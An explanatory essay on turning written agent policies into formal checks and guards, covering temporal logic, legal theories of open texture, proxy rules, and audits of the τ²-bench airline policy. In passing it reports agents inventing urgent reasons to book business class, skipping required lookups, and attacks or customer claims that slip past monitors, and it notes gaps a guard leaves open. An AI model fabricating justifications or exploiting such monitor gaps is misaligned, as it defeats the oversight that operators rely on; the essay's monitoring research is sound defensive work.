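# Procedural rules in agent operating policies that resist formal encoding

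## What it takes to check a written rule against an agent's record

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as functions that look up a customer, change a booking, issue a refund or send an email. Organisations that use agents in customer service, travel booking or procurement give them an operating policy, the written rules for the job. These policies are written in ordinary prose, often originally for human staff, and they mix very different kinds of requirements. One page of a retailer's policy may include a 30-day limit on returns, a request for a courteous tone, and a requirement to make a "reasonable effort" to reach customers who have stopped responding.

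Reading every conversation to check whether an agent followed its policy takes too long, so evaluators try to turn each rule into a test that a computer can run on the record of what the agent did. This works for many rules. For others, the test ends up checking something different from the rule, and its output doesn't show the difference. Two fields bear on the problem. Computer scientists have a mature theory of checking sequences of events against formulas, and legal philosophers have argued for most of a century about words in rules that stay inexact however carefully the rules are drafted.

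### The record and the test

A trace is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls with their arguments, and results from one run. Here is a short invented trace from a retailer's customer-service agent.

| Step | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks for a refund on order 4471 | |
| 2 | Call: find_user(email = r.osei@example.com) | user 209 |
| 3 | Call: get_order(order = 4471) | owner: user 209; price: £38 |
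| 4 | Call: issue_refund(order = 4471, amount = 38) | success |
| 5 | The agent tells the customer that the money is on its way | |
| 6 | Call: close_case(case = 88) | success |

The contents of a trace are a design decision. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records the tool's name, arguments and result, and the position of each step. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds information about the state of the tools, such as who owns an order. One team may therefore be able to check a rule that the other cannot.

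A trace predicate is a fixed procedure that takes one trace and returns true or false. Running it requires no interpretation, so it always gives the same answer for the same trace. Evaluators often write trace predicates in temporal logic, which adds operators for order in time to ordinary logic. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), linear temporal logic and its relatives have become the main specification language for agent plans. A formula's atoms are its smallest yes-or-no statements, such as "the agent issues a refund at this step".

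### An easy rule, encoded in full

Suppose the policy tells the agent to issue no refund until it has verified the customer's identity. Two atoms are enough. Let *verified* be true at a step where the agent calls find_user and the result is not an error, and let *refund* be true at a step where the agent calls issue_refund. The rule becomes

`(¬refund U verified) ∨ G ¬refund`

The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". U means "until", so φ U ψ holds when ψ is true at some step and φ is true at every step before it. G means "globally", or true at every step. The whole formula means that either no refund occurs before the first successful verification, or no refund occurs at all. Logicians shorten it to `¬refund W verified`, where W is "weak until". The second half of the formula is needed because many customers only want to know the opening hours, and those harmless runs would fail a plain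 "until", which requires a verification to occur.

On the trace above, *verified* first becomes true at step 2 and *refund* at step 4, so the formula is true. If the two calls were swapped, it would be false, although each call is legitimate on its own. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a formula of the same form for "refund only after a policy check" and point out that a checker that looks at one call at a time cannot catch the violation.

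The formula would still pass an agent that verified Ms Osei and then refunded somebody else's order. The fix is to tie the atoms to particular orders and owners, so that the agent may not refund an order until it has verified that order's owner. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for travel booking. Its manual requires a distance check before any booking, and in its encoding a check on Toronto–Chicago does not permit booking a ticket from Toronto to Montreal.

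Kamath and colleagues encode a rule from the policy of the retail agent in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. The rule tells the agent to "confirm the user ID by email or name+zip before proceeding with any task". Their formula allows a call that fetches order details only if an earlier lookup by email succeeded, and the order exists and belongs to the user that the lookup returned. The printed formula covers only one of the two ways to verify a customer and one of many tasks, so a full encoding needs more clauses of the same kind. Writing them is tedious but doesn't require deciding what any word in the rule means.

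Once a rule is encoded this way, the same formula can score a finished trace or drive a guard, a program that inspects a tool call and allows or blocks it before it runs. If a rule requires verification before a refund, no later step can repair a run that issued the refund first, so the guard must block the refund when the agent attempts it. An unfinished run can't permanently break a rule such as "Send a confirmation after every refund", because the confirmation may still come. The monitor that Xiao and colleagues built keeps such a duty pending until the session ends. Kamath and colleagues report that, with their guard in place, conformance to the tool-use policies rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The guarantee applies to the formulas, so it extends to the policy only as far as the formulas match it.

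### A hard rule with an easy formula

Now take "Make a reasonable effort to reach the customer before closing the case." This too is a rule about order, and the formula has the same shape:

`(¬close_case U reasonable_effort) ∨ G ¬close_case`

Suppose a rule requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to contact the customer before closing a case. A faithful translation into temporal logic is that either no closure occurs before the agent has made a reasonable effort, or no closure occurs at all. This can't be checked against a record until somebody supplies a procedure for deciding whether the atom *reasonable_effort* is true, because temporal logic takes the truth of each atom as given. Nearly everyone would fail an agent that sends one email at two in the morning and closes the case twenty minutes later, and pass one that phones twice in a week, leaves a voicemail and writes to the address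 on file. It is harder to judge an agent that sends one email and gets no reply for four working days, or one that twice calls a number the customer had already reported as out of date.

Toolmakers have handled vague terms such as "reasonable effort" in opposite ways. Elkoussy and Perez let users add "open predicates", Boolean functions of their own; the example in their paper tests whether an integer is even. A user could add a function called *reasonable_effort* the same way, but it would have to count something or call a language model. If it calls a model, interpretation happens at run time, and the evaluator is using a judging model, a language model that decides whether a trace complied, rather than a trace predicate. Xiao and colleagues instead fix the vocabulary in advance: tool calls, patterns in arguments and results, counts, permissions, and elapsed time. Rule writers can express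 "reasonable effort" in that vocabulary only by choosing numbers, which at least puts the choice where a reviewer will see it.

At least one published method turns vague phrases into logical predicates by design. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate usage policies from nine AI companies, and prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents, into first-order logic, the logic of objects, properties and relations. The prompt recommends folding short modifiers into a single predicate, such as `SensitiveData(d)`, and using separate predicates when there are many modifiers, as in `Data(d) ∧ IsSensitive(d)` (d is data, and d is sensitive). One example translates "Do not compromise the privacy of others" into a formula with the predicates *User*, *Person*, *Privacy* and *Compromise*. The prompts forbid the model to rephrase the verb or add anything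 the sentence does not state, so the vague word has to reappear as the name of a predicate.

Lu and colleagues had a language model judge the translations, and it rated 92% of them logically correct. That score measures only whether a formula matches its sentence. A formula that turns "sensitive" into `IsSensitive` is correct by that measure, even if there is no way to tell whether a given file is sensitive. Lu and colleagues don't need a way to tell, because they use the formulas to generate test questions for chatbots, not to grade traces. An evaluator who used the formulas for grading would still have to work out how to evaluate `IsSensitive`, which is the hard part. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a "semantic gap" that machine translation from prose to logic leaves open. Vague terms like `IsSensitive` are a further problem, because they would still be vague after a perfect translation.

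The travel manual that Anand and colleagues encode contains a milder case. An agent may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat on the route. In the formal version, a booking whose class argument is "business" requires the atom *business_allowed* to be true. That atom combines two conditions, one much harder to check than the other. A seat search settles whether economy is full, but it is harder to tell whether a reason is urgent, or even real. In their experiments, agents often made up an urgent reason and then tried to book business class. Their system uses a language model to label the task description and any tool outputs in natural language, so that model most likely judges urgency.

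### What legal philosophers call the difficulty

The best-known example of the problem comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's 1958 essay "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals", in which a rule forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are less clear, and the rule's author may never have thought about them. Hart called the clear cases the core of a term's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He argued that nobody can deduce the answer from the rule in the penumbra, so a judge has to choose, and will consider the rule's purpose when choosing.

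That same year, Lon Fuller objected that purpose matters even in a rule's core cases. His example was a group of local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but few people would think the rule was aimed at it. If Fuller is right, even the atom *vehicle* needs interpretation each time someone applies the rule, and a trace predicate is at best a good guess about ordinary cases. Frederick Schauer, siding with Hart, answers that the truck is a problem for the rule precisely because the word does cover it. A rule's wording can determine a result independently of its purpose, and sometimes that result is bad. Schauer's position is more convenient for someone writing tests, since it allows a predicate to encode a foolish rule correctly.

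In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart described the problem as "open texture", a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann had introduced in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". Waismann distinguished it from vagueness, which a more precise definition can fix. "Heap" is vague because people use it inconsistently. "Gold" is not vague in daily use, but it still has open texture. If a substance passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation, no existing definition would settle whether it was gold. Amending the definition to deal with radiation would still leave other surprises uncovered, because nobody can list in advance every case that may arise.

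Every atom has doubtful cases, even *verified* in the easy rule about refunds. A woman with power of attorney might write on behalf of her father and give his email address and postcode. The lookup succeeds, so *verified* returns true, but the policy's author may not have decided whether this counts as verifying the customer's identity. *Verified* is still usable because such cases are rare and most organisations will happily accept the lookup result. With "reasonable effort", doubtful cases turn up every day.

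"Rules Versus Standards" (1992), by the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. "Drive no faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule because its content is complete before anyone drives. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because a court decides afterward what speed was reasonable for a particular driver on a particular road. Either can be simple or complex. By this definition a trace predicate is always a rule, because its content must be complete when the code is finished. Encoding a standard as a trace predicate therefore means deciding in advance, for all cases, what the standard left to a judge.

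The usual way to do that work is to write a proxy rule, a checkable rule that replaces one nobody can check directly. For the closure policy, it might require three contact attempts over at least seven days. Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) describes two ways a rule can fail to match the reason behind it. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs to spare its diners disturbance. The ban is over-inclusive because it shuts out a guide dog that would have slept under the table, and under-inclusive because it lets in a man who shouts into his phone. The same terms apply to a proxy rule and the policy sentence it replaces. Three attempts in seven days is over-inclusive if it faults an agent for closing a case after the customer wrote back and asked for no more calls. It is under-inclusive if it passes three calls to a dead number.

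Proxies like this appear even in encodings of rules that look precise. Another τ-bench rule sends refunds to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card". Kamath and colleagues' condition compares the chosen method with the one on the order, and otherwise accepts any method whose identifier contains the string "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation. On its own, though, the condition does not test whether the gift card already exists in the customer's account, so the encoding is slightly under-inclusive unless another check covers this.

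Elkoussy and Perez provide a rare measurement of the gap between a proxy and the rule it stands for. They tested whether agents answering questions about software projects had relied on evidence from their tools or on memory. Their predicate requires every file path, identifier and number in the final answer to occur somewhere in a tool's output. Over 1,917 traces, it passed 20.9% of answers, while a language model that judged from the whole trace whether the evidence supported each claim passed only 6.4%. The model can also be wrong, but the direction of the gap makes sense because an answer can mention only files that the agent opened and still describe them wrongly. A refusal passes the predicate automatically because it contains no identifiers to look up, and Elkoussy and Perez found that refusals made up most of the larger models' apparent improvement under a stricter prompt.

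### Five obstacles

Vague terms are the most familiar reason a rule resists encoding, but there are others, and they need different remedies. It helps to ask whether the problem is in the rule or in the agent's record, because better logging fixes only problems in the record.

Terms such as "reasonable", "urgent" and "sensitive" are undecided because the rule doesn't define their boundaries. Two reviewers with a complete recording of the agent's actions and the customer's phone records may still disagree about whether the agent's effort was reasonable.

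Rules about wording and tone are also hard because of what they require, though in a different way. "Apologise sincerely" or "Do not raise false hopes" may leave human readers in full agreement, with every word of the message in the trace. The trouble is that no fixed procedure gets from the characters to the meaning. In the vocabulary of Xiao and colleagues, tests on the agent's speech amount to matching a pattern in the text and counting words or characters. A pattern that forbids the word "guarantee" catches "I can't guarantee that" and misses "you'll definitely have it by Friday". Their own results show the limit. On a set of 571 agent records, 301 of them unsafe, their checker reached 97.0% precision and 87.0% recall, and they describe the cases that it missed as semantic, beyond what a deterministic check on tool calls can decide. When they replayed recorded attacks in which hostile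 text had steered the agent, 82% of the attacks that got past the monitor involved no malicious tool call; in some the harm lay in the agent's reply. (With a voice agent the recording can add a problem of its own, if the log keeps a transcript and throws away the sound.)

Some rules depend on the agent's mental state. Suppose a policy allows goodwill discounts but forbids offering one to head off a complaint, and an agent offers ten per cent after a late delivery. The tool call, the amount and the polite message are the same whether the offer is permitted or forbidden, so no predicate on the agent's conduct can tell the two cases apart. This difficulty comes from the rule's dependence on purpose, and logging the model's written reasoning would not remove it. That reasoning may or may not reflect what produced the offer, and it is unclear what it would even mean for a language model to have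 a purpose.

Missing evidence is the one obstacle that comes from the recording rather than the rule. The τ-bench refund rule depends on which card the customer originally used. That fact is clear-cut, but if the agent never looked it up, the history of calls won't contain it. Kamath and colleagues let their formulas query the tools' state directly, noting that such details "may not be explicitly available in the history of tool inputs and outputs". Xiao and colleagues work from the recorded calls alone and leave out of their τ²-bench contracts the rules that need facts from the database. Recording more can supply missing evidence without changing the rule, but no log will contain what a customer said to a neighbour, and a log is only as reliable as the software that writes it. A test can also ignore evidence that the trace does contain, a separate fault that is easy to confuse with missing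 evidence. Anand and colleagues found that one benchmark's evaluator accepted some incorrect traces because it did not check the relevant tool arguments.

The last obstacle is a rule that compares several traces, such as "treat similar customers alike". Suppose the policy permits either granting or refusing a £20 credit for a late parcel. In trace A the agent grants the credit, and in trace B it refuses a customer in the same position. Each trace is acceptable alone, but together they break the rule. No trace predicate can express this rule, because a collection of traces passes a trace predicate exactly when each member passes it separately. If A and B each pass, the pair passes too, but equal treatment requires the pair to fail.

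Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements in their paper "Hyperproperties" (2008). An ordinary property of traces is the set of acceptable traces. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it sorts whole collections of runs into acceptable and unacceptable. One of their examples is a limit on average response time, and a single slow run does not show that the limit was broken. Another is the security requirement that secret inputs should not affect what an outsider can observe, and showing a violation takes at least two runs. Elkoussy and Perez say that their logic cannot express hyperproperties. The obstacle is the form of the rule, since one trace, however detailed, does not show what happened in another. An evaluator with an archive of traces can still write a fixed test on pairs, requiring that whenever two customers are similar, their credits match. That test needs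 no judgement at run time, but somebody must first define "similar", which the rule left undecided.

A rule can be hard to check for more than one reason. If a rule requires "reasonable effort," the meaning of that term is unsettled, and if staff also make phone calls outside the agent's system, some of the evidence is missing too. Better logging would help with the calls, but someone would still have to decide what counts as reasonable effort.

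### Encoding a rule and changing it

Anyone can write some predicate for any rule, but when a rule resists formal encoding, nobody can write the predicate without changing what the rule requires. Replacing "reasonable effort" with "three attempts in seven days" settles in advance many cases that the original wording leaves to whoever judges them, and it settles some of them differently from how a sensible judge would. An organisation that adopts the proxy has therefore amended its policy. It may have good reasons to do so, since staff and customers then know what to expect, but an agent's perfect score on the new rule is not yet evidence that it complied with the old one.

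*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) goes further, arguing that some practical knowledge is "destroyed by the act of formalization". It counts Hart's open texture among the reasons why certain tasks done entirely on computers will keep resisting reliable automation, however good the models become. The argument is philosophical, with no experiments to support it. It also conflates resistance to encoding with resistance to automation, which the refund desk example shows to be separate. A standard resists encoding if no fixed procedure reproduces it. A model that reads the trace and decides whether the effort was reasonable is still applying the standard, though nobody has encoded it, and only testing can show how well it does so.

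## One airline agent's policy, sorted clause by clause

The obstacles to formal encoding are easier to judge in one complete policy than in invented examples. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a language model plays the customer while an agent tries to resolve the request within the company's rules. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) prints the airline agent's full policy, and in 2026 two research teams sorted its rules. One team found that ordinary code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements. The other found that 29 of 43 depend on something besides the agent's next tool call. Both counts are defensible, and comparing them shows which obstacles an engineer can remove.

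### The airline's rules

The agent has six tools that read the airline's database and six that change it. It can book, modify and cancel trips and send compensation certificates. Much of the policy is plain facts and arithmetic. A reservation holds at most five passengers, a gold member in business class gets four free checked bags, and nobody can change the flights on a basic economy ticket. If a customer has already flown part of a trip, the agent must pass a cancellation request to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer bought insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

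Other clauses govern the conversation. Before any action that updates the booking database, the agent must list the details and "obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed". It must not give "subjective recommendations or comments", add checked bags "that the user does not need", or offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks". Customers who qualify and complain about a cancelled flight can get a certificate worth $100 per passenger. Those who complain about a delay can get $50 per passenger, but only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation.

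Even the confirmation rule leaves a programmer to decide which actions it covers. It applies to "any actions that update the booking database" and then gives a list in brackets. In the original *τ-bench* (2024) the list included "upgrading cabin class", which left some doubt about downgrades, and the newer version has "changing cabin class" instead. Neither list mentions cancelling a trip, although a cancellation updates the database, so it is unclear whether the list is meant to be complete. This is a drafting gap, and it is much easier to deal with than "reasonable effort" because one extra sentence in the policy would settle it for every later run.

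The benchmark's scoring does not test most of these clauses individually. Depending on the task, it compares the final database with the expected one, looks for required information in the agent's messages, or checks the conversation against an assertion written in plain English. An agent that books the right flight without asking for a "yes" can pass if no assertion covers the omission. The older answer keys were also unreliable. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists known faults in 24 of the 50, including contradictions with the policy.

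The policy is short by commercial standards. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that policy prompts in real use run up to about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), compared with roughly 1,000 in τ-bench. The proportions below therefore describe one short, tidy document and may differ for a long policy that several departments have added to.

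### What ordinary code can enforce

Few benchmarks contain rules as definite as the airline's. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) surveys benchmarks that test the security or safety of tool-using agents. A language model screened the titles and abstracts of 413 papers, after its decisions closely matched a human annotator's on a sample of 100. The researchers then read the remaining 301 papers and kept 80 benchmarks. Of these, 61% give the agent no policy, and 24% state only a goal without defining its main word, as in "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill". Only seven benchmarks (9%) contain rules that a reader could check against a record. The other five gave too little information to classify.

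Where the policy is missing, only the answer keys define the expected behaviour, and they can conflict. In CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark of sales and service work, two tasks ask whether a sales lead should count as qualified. The agent must answer the question that begins "After assessing recent discussions" but refuse the one that begins "Considering recent discussions" as a breach of privacy. Hong and colleagues planned to write explicit rules for benchmarks of this kind but dropped the idea because no single rule fits both answers.

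They turned instead to benchmarks with usable rules. They split the policies of τ²-bench and CAR-bench, which simulates a voice assistant in a car, into 120 and 18 sentences, respectively. MedAgentBench, a test of assistants for medical records, has no such policy, so they had language models generate one, which makes its figures weaker evidence about what a hospital would require. They set aside sentences that only describe something, such as the contents of a customer's profile. For each remaining requirement, they asked whether any of six mechanisms, which they call symbolic guardrails, could enforce it.

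| Mechanism | How it works | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Code checks a call's arguments, if necessary against the database, before the call runs | Refuse to cancel a ticket that belongs to somebody else |
| Schema constraint | Code rejects output that has the wrong form | Accept only a valid tool call or a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Code restricts the order of calls | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
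| Information flow | Code tracks where data may travel | Keep other passengers' details away from the agent |
| User confirmation | A fixed program, not the model, asks the customer to confirm | Ask before every cancellation |
| Response template | Fixed text replaces text that the model would write | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |

On this test, code can enforce 42 of 51 requirements in τ²-bench, 17 of 18 in CAR-bench and 34 of 57 in MedAgentBench, or 74% overall. One author wrote a guard for each requirement judged enforceable and tested it on the benchmark's data. API validation alone covers 81% of the enforceable requirements in τ²-bench. Only five requirements in the study need temporal logic or information-flow tracking, all from MedAgentBench. Many rules that seem to be about the order of actions actually depend on the state of the database at the time of the call.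 For example, code inside the cancellation tool can stop an agent from cancelling a trip that has begun by checking whether any flight has departed, regardless of what the agent did earlier.

The 33 requirements that code could not enforce fall into four groups. One covers persona and interaction style, such as telling a medical assistant to stay neutral. Another forbids unsupported information, which in the airline policy means anything that neither the customer nor a tool provided. A third covers rules that leave room for common sense. The ban on unprompted compensation belongs there because someone has to judge what counts as an explicit request.

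The remaining clauses require the agent to follow a procedure. They also resist formal encoding, which is surprising because temporal logic exists to express order. Under the airline policy, the agent must obtain the customer's ID and then ask for the trip type, origin and destination. These steps take place in free text, not tool calls. A formula can easily place "asked for the trip type" after "obtained the ID", but, as with rules about tone, no fixed procedure reliably recognises that a message asked for the trip type.

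Hong and colleagues suggest ways around some of these. A developer could divide a booking among several sub-agents, each handling one stage, so that the second cannot start until the first has finished. That is stronger than the original rule and requires a new architecture. For compensation, they suggest a weaker rule that blocks the tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can easily apply this rule, but it is a proxy. It is also under-inclusive regardless of the customer's wording, because the policy forbids *offering* compensation and the block stops only the tool call, so an agent could still promise a certificate in conversation.

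Hong and colleagues ran the τ²-bench airline tasks with the rules in the prompt and recorded how often their guards would have stepped in. GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable requirement in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%. With the guards switched on, the figure was zero by construction. Task completion rose from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5, but with only 50 tasks neither increase was statistically significant. The zero covers only requirements that code can enforce, so an agent that made up a baggage fee in every conversation could still have no recorded violations.

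### What the pending call leaves out

In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) asked a narrower question about the same policy. They extracted 43 requirements by hand and asked whether each could be checked using only the arguments of the pending call, arithmetic and fixed tables. That was enough for 14. Counting the letters in their catalogue shows that, of the other 29, 15 also need the conversation, 10 need the result of an earlier lookup, and 4 need both. The table shows a selection of the requirements.

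| Rule | Label | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| At most five passengers | Call alone | The list of passengers in the call |
| Payment methods must already be in the customer's profile | Lookup | The profile |
| No cancellation once a flight has departed | Lookup | Flight status |
| Explicit "yes" before any update | Conversation | The agent's summary and the customer's reply |
| Ask about travel insurance | Conversation | Whether the agent asked |
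| Cancel only on one of four grounds | Both | Three lookups, and the customer's stated reason |
| No "subjective recommendations" | Conversation | The meaning of the agent's messages |
| No bags that the customer "does not need" | Conversation | What the customer needs |

The label "conversation" covers very different difficulties. A transcript normally shows whether the customer said yes, but it shows much less clearly what luggage the customer needs.

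Kang and colleagues back their audit with a theorem about guards that see only the pending call. Let A be the call and H everything that happened before it. Let Y be 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability that it complies, given both H and A. The guard sees only A and gives it a score g between 0 and 1. Its penalty is (Y − g)², a measure known as the Brier loss. The smallest average penalty that any such guard can reach is

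`E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]`

where E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The proof is short. For a given history, the expected penalty splits into p(1 − p), which no choice of score can reduce, and (p − g)². The guard must use one g for all the histories that end in the same call, and the best choice is the average of p over those histories. What remains is the average squared distance of p from its own average, which is the variance. A guard that reads the history can set g equal to p each time and pays only the first term.

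Suppose that 100 conversations end in the same call, which books the same flight for the same passenger with the same card. In 90 of them the customer said yes to a full summary, so the call complies. In the other 10 the agent skipped the question, so the call breaks the confirmation rule. A guard that checks only the call must treat all 100 alike, so it either allows 10 bookings that the customer never confirmed or blocks 90 legitimate ones. If it gives a score between 0 and 1 instead, its best score is 0.9. The squared error is then 0.01 in 90 cases and 0.81 in 10, or 0.09 on average. A guard that reads the conversation can correctly score each call 1 or 0, for an error of 0.

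Real conversations are less clear-cut. Suppose that half the histories end in "Yes, book it", said just after the agent corrected a date, and a careful reader puts the chance of valid consent at 0.9. The other half end in "sounds good, I'll check with my wife", which the reader puts at 0.2. The reader's expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 in the first half and 0.16 in the second, for an average of 0.125. A guard without access to the conversation does best by scoring every case 0.55, which gives an expected error of 0.2475. Showing the guard the conversation would remove the extra 0.1225. More careful reading would not remove the remaining 0.125, because it comes from what the customers said and from how loosely the policy defines consent.

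Kang and colleagues rightly describe the result as a standard decomposition. It holds for any evidence that a checker lacks, not just conversation. If a guard can query the database but not read the dialogue, the ten requirements that need only a lookup still drop out of the second term.

PolicyGuard is a verifier model placed between the agent and its tools. Before any call that would change the database, it receives the policy and the history, then either allows the call or blocks it with a message to the agent about what is missing. In 26 of the 50 airline tasks, the correct outcome is a change to a booking. Kang and colleagues ran each of these tasks four times, for 104 runs, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. When the verifier had the policy text and the full history, 26% of the runs succeeded. When they removed only the messages between agent and customer, keeping every tool call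 and result, no booking change went through in any of the 104 runs.

This is what the theorem predicts for a rule that attaches to every change. Each change needs a "yes" from the conversation, which the verifier could no longer see. But the theorem predicts only that the verifier must make mistakes, and the instructions determined which kind. The prompt template tells the verifier to count a required action as unmet if it never took place, so it blocked changes when it had no evidence of a "yes". A verifier with the opposite default would have let through unconfirmed bookings instead. A verifier that blocks everything will always do well on tasks where the right response is to refuse, and on the 24 such tasks the blinded verifier got 99.0% of runs correct, against 95.8% for the verifier that could see the conversation.

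The full version of PolicyGuard gives the verifier the dialogue, the policy text and a checklist for each tool. Kang and colleagues count a task as passed only if all four runs succeed. By that measure, the pass rate rose from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gains came mostly from refusals, and the verifier made no significant difference on tasks that require a change.

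Having a model read the conversation also introduced mistakes that a lookup would not make. With Gemini as verifier, PolicyGuard rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the reply was not the literal word "yes". That task succeeded in one of four runs, compared with all four when there was no verifier. In another case, the verifier accepted the agent's claim that a gift card held $200 and would cover a $192 fare difference. The booking system then refused the payment because the card's balance was too low. Balances should be checked with a lookup instead of a language model.

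### Why the counts differ

Some of Kang and colleagues' labels look wrong, and the errors tend toward marking rules as checkable when they aren't. For example, they label rule R7, which bans compensation for any reason not listed, as checkable from the call alone. But the tool that sends a certificate takes only a customer and an amount. A $100 certificate could compensate one passenger whose flight was cancelled, two whose flight was delayed, or, against the rule, a customer whom a steward insulted. The call is the same in all three cases, and only the complaint distinguishes them. A checker could catch odd amounts, such as $70, but that is a much weaker test.

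M4 has a similar fault. It forbids flight changes that alter the origin, destination or type of trip. The call identifies the reservation and the new flights, so checking whether the origin has changed requires looking up the old booking. Kang and colleagues label M10, under which customers can add bags but not remove them, as needing a lookup because a checker needs the current number of bags. To be consistent, they should put M4 in the same class. M9, under which passengers who change cabin are charged or refunded the fare difference, is doubtful too because the old fare is not in the call, although the clause may describe what the booking system does rather than what the agent must do.

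Moving R7 and M4 raises the total from 29 to 31 of 43, or 72%. Kang and colleagues instead moved three borderline rules (M10 and the two compensation formulas) to the "call alone" class, which lowers the total from 29 to 26, or 60%. On all of these counts, most of the rules need information beyond the pending call. M4 joins the lookups, which a guard with access to the database can handle, but R7 joins the rules that depend on the conversation, bringing their number to 20.

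That split accounts for much of the gap between the audits. Kang and colleagues ask whether a checker can decide from the call alone, while Hong and colleagues ask whether an engineer could enforce the requirement by any mechanism, including a database query or a change in how the customer confirms. Kang and colleagues therefore place the rule against cancelling a trip that has begun outside the call, but Hong and colleagues treat it as a leading example of an easy check that benchmark designers neglected. The two counts also can't be subtracted from each other, because one team started from sentences and the other from requirements that it divided up by hand.

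Kang and colleagues' comparison shows that the narrower question applies to few real guards. They class ToolGuard, an earlier system that generates a Python check for each tool, as having access only to arguments. Yet they estimate in their appendix that its checks make seven to ten database lookups in each run that requires a change, none of which appear in the trace. ToolGuard still blocked far too much, lowering the pass rate on Sonnet from 72% to 58%, but lack of access to the database can't be the reason.

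Hong and colleagues' count also has a limit for scoring existing traces, because several of their guards need information that the original calls lack. For example, the cancellation tool takes only a ticket number, and their version adds the customer's ID so that code can compare it with the ticket's owner. To score runs made with the old tools, they had to pause the agent, ask it to repeat the call with the extra argument, and then resume the run. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, 10% of runs ended with the verdict "unknown" because the agent did not repeat its call. An evaluator who has only finished traces cannot ask the agent to repeat calls. The added ID also does not prove that the customer owns the ticket, since an agent that has looked up the ticket could copy the owner's ID into the call. A login would be better evidence.

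### What a lookup or a button settles

A guard with access to the database has the evidence it needs for every rule that depends on a recorded fact, such as a profile, fare, membership level, flight status or booking time. This includes three of the four grounds for cancelling. However, the guard's own lookup doesn't show whether the agent checked the database. Some policies require the agent to check before acting, as τ²-bench's retail policy does for the status of an order. An evaluator needs the agent's trace to verify that it did, and the trace is sufficient. Kang and colleagues examined the changes that agents made on tasks that required a change, and found that the agents had skipped a necessary lookup before 15% to 34% of those changes, depending on the model. A test of the final database missed these runs because they could still end with the correct booking.

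Changing the interface can settle many of the rules that depend on conversation. For the confirmation rule, the system can print the pending call's arguments in a fixed format and show a button, instead of leaving the agent to describe the booking and interpret the reply. A click creates an event in the trace that records exactly what the customer saw, and the guard lets the call run only if its arguments match those of the latest click. A reply such as "sounds good" no longer counts as confirmation, so no one has to interpret it. In the worked example above, p becomes 0 or 1 for every history, and the 0.125 that careful reading could not remove disappears along with the rest.

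With the button, a customer who types "yes, go ahead" has to confirm again, and telephone calls need a substitute, such as a key press. A click also shows only that somebody clicked, not that the customer read the summary. An airline that adopts the button has amended its policy, since the original wording accepts a "yes" in conversation. Most airlines would probably accept these drawbacks. Kang and colleagues tested simulated customers who claimed to have confirmed everything earlier in the session, or said that a supervisor had already approved the request. The supervisor claim reduced PolicyGuard's correct refusals from a perfect 24 tasks to 21. The button prevents both tricks because a claim made in conversation can't replace a click.

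The same treatment works for eight more of the 20 rules that depend on the conversation. A login replaces the three requirements to obtain the customer's ID, and a list of the customer's own trips replaces the two on helping to find a reservation number. A form can collect the trip type, origin and destination, a tick-box can offer insurance, and a menu can record the reason for cancelling. An airline that made all these changes would have rebuilt much of its website, and the agent's remaining purpose might be unclear. Customers would also lose some of the chance to explain themselves in their own words, which is partly why people choose an agent over a form.

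Even with the form, some of the information collected remains uncertain. Travel insurance covers cancellation "given health or weather reasons". If the customer selects "health" from a menu, code can check the selection but not whether it is true. The policy requires a reason but no proof, so the airline has in effect accepted the stated reason in place of the actual one, and a predicate on the menu entry tests what the airline accepts. But the menu doesn't settle whether a customer who is exhausted after a bereavement has a health reason. If the airline leaves that choice to customers, the standard is applied by people with a stake in the answer.

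Neither remedy works for some other clauses. Whether the agent gave a "subjective recommendation" depends on the meaning of sentences the trace already records in full. The airline can reduce the problem by replacing more of the agent's messages with templates, up to the point where the agent no longer writes anything itself. The ban on unsupported information poses a similar problem, and Elkoussy and Perez's test for matching identifiers is only a proxy for compliance with it.

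The clause on checked bags depends on what the customer needs, which may not appear in the database or the conversation. A family moving abroad may need six bags and mention none, and a nervous traveller may ask for three and need one. Kang and colleagues' catalogue words the rule as "Do not add checked bags the user did not request". Requests can be found in a transcript or recorded on a form, so this wording is far easier to check, and it probably gives the same result for most customers. But it is a proxy rule, and it entered the audit as a paraphrase, before anyone had written any code.

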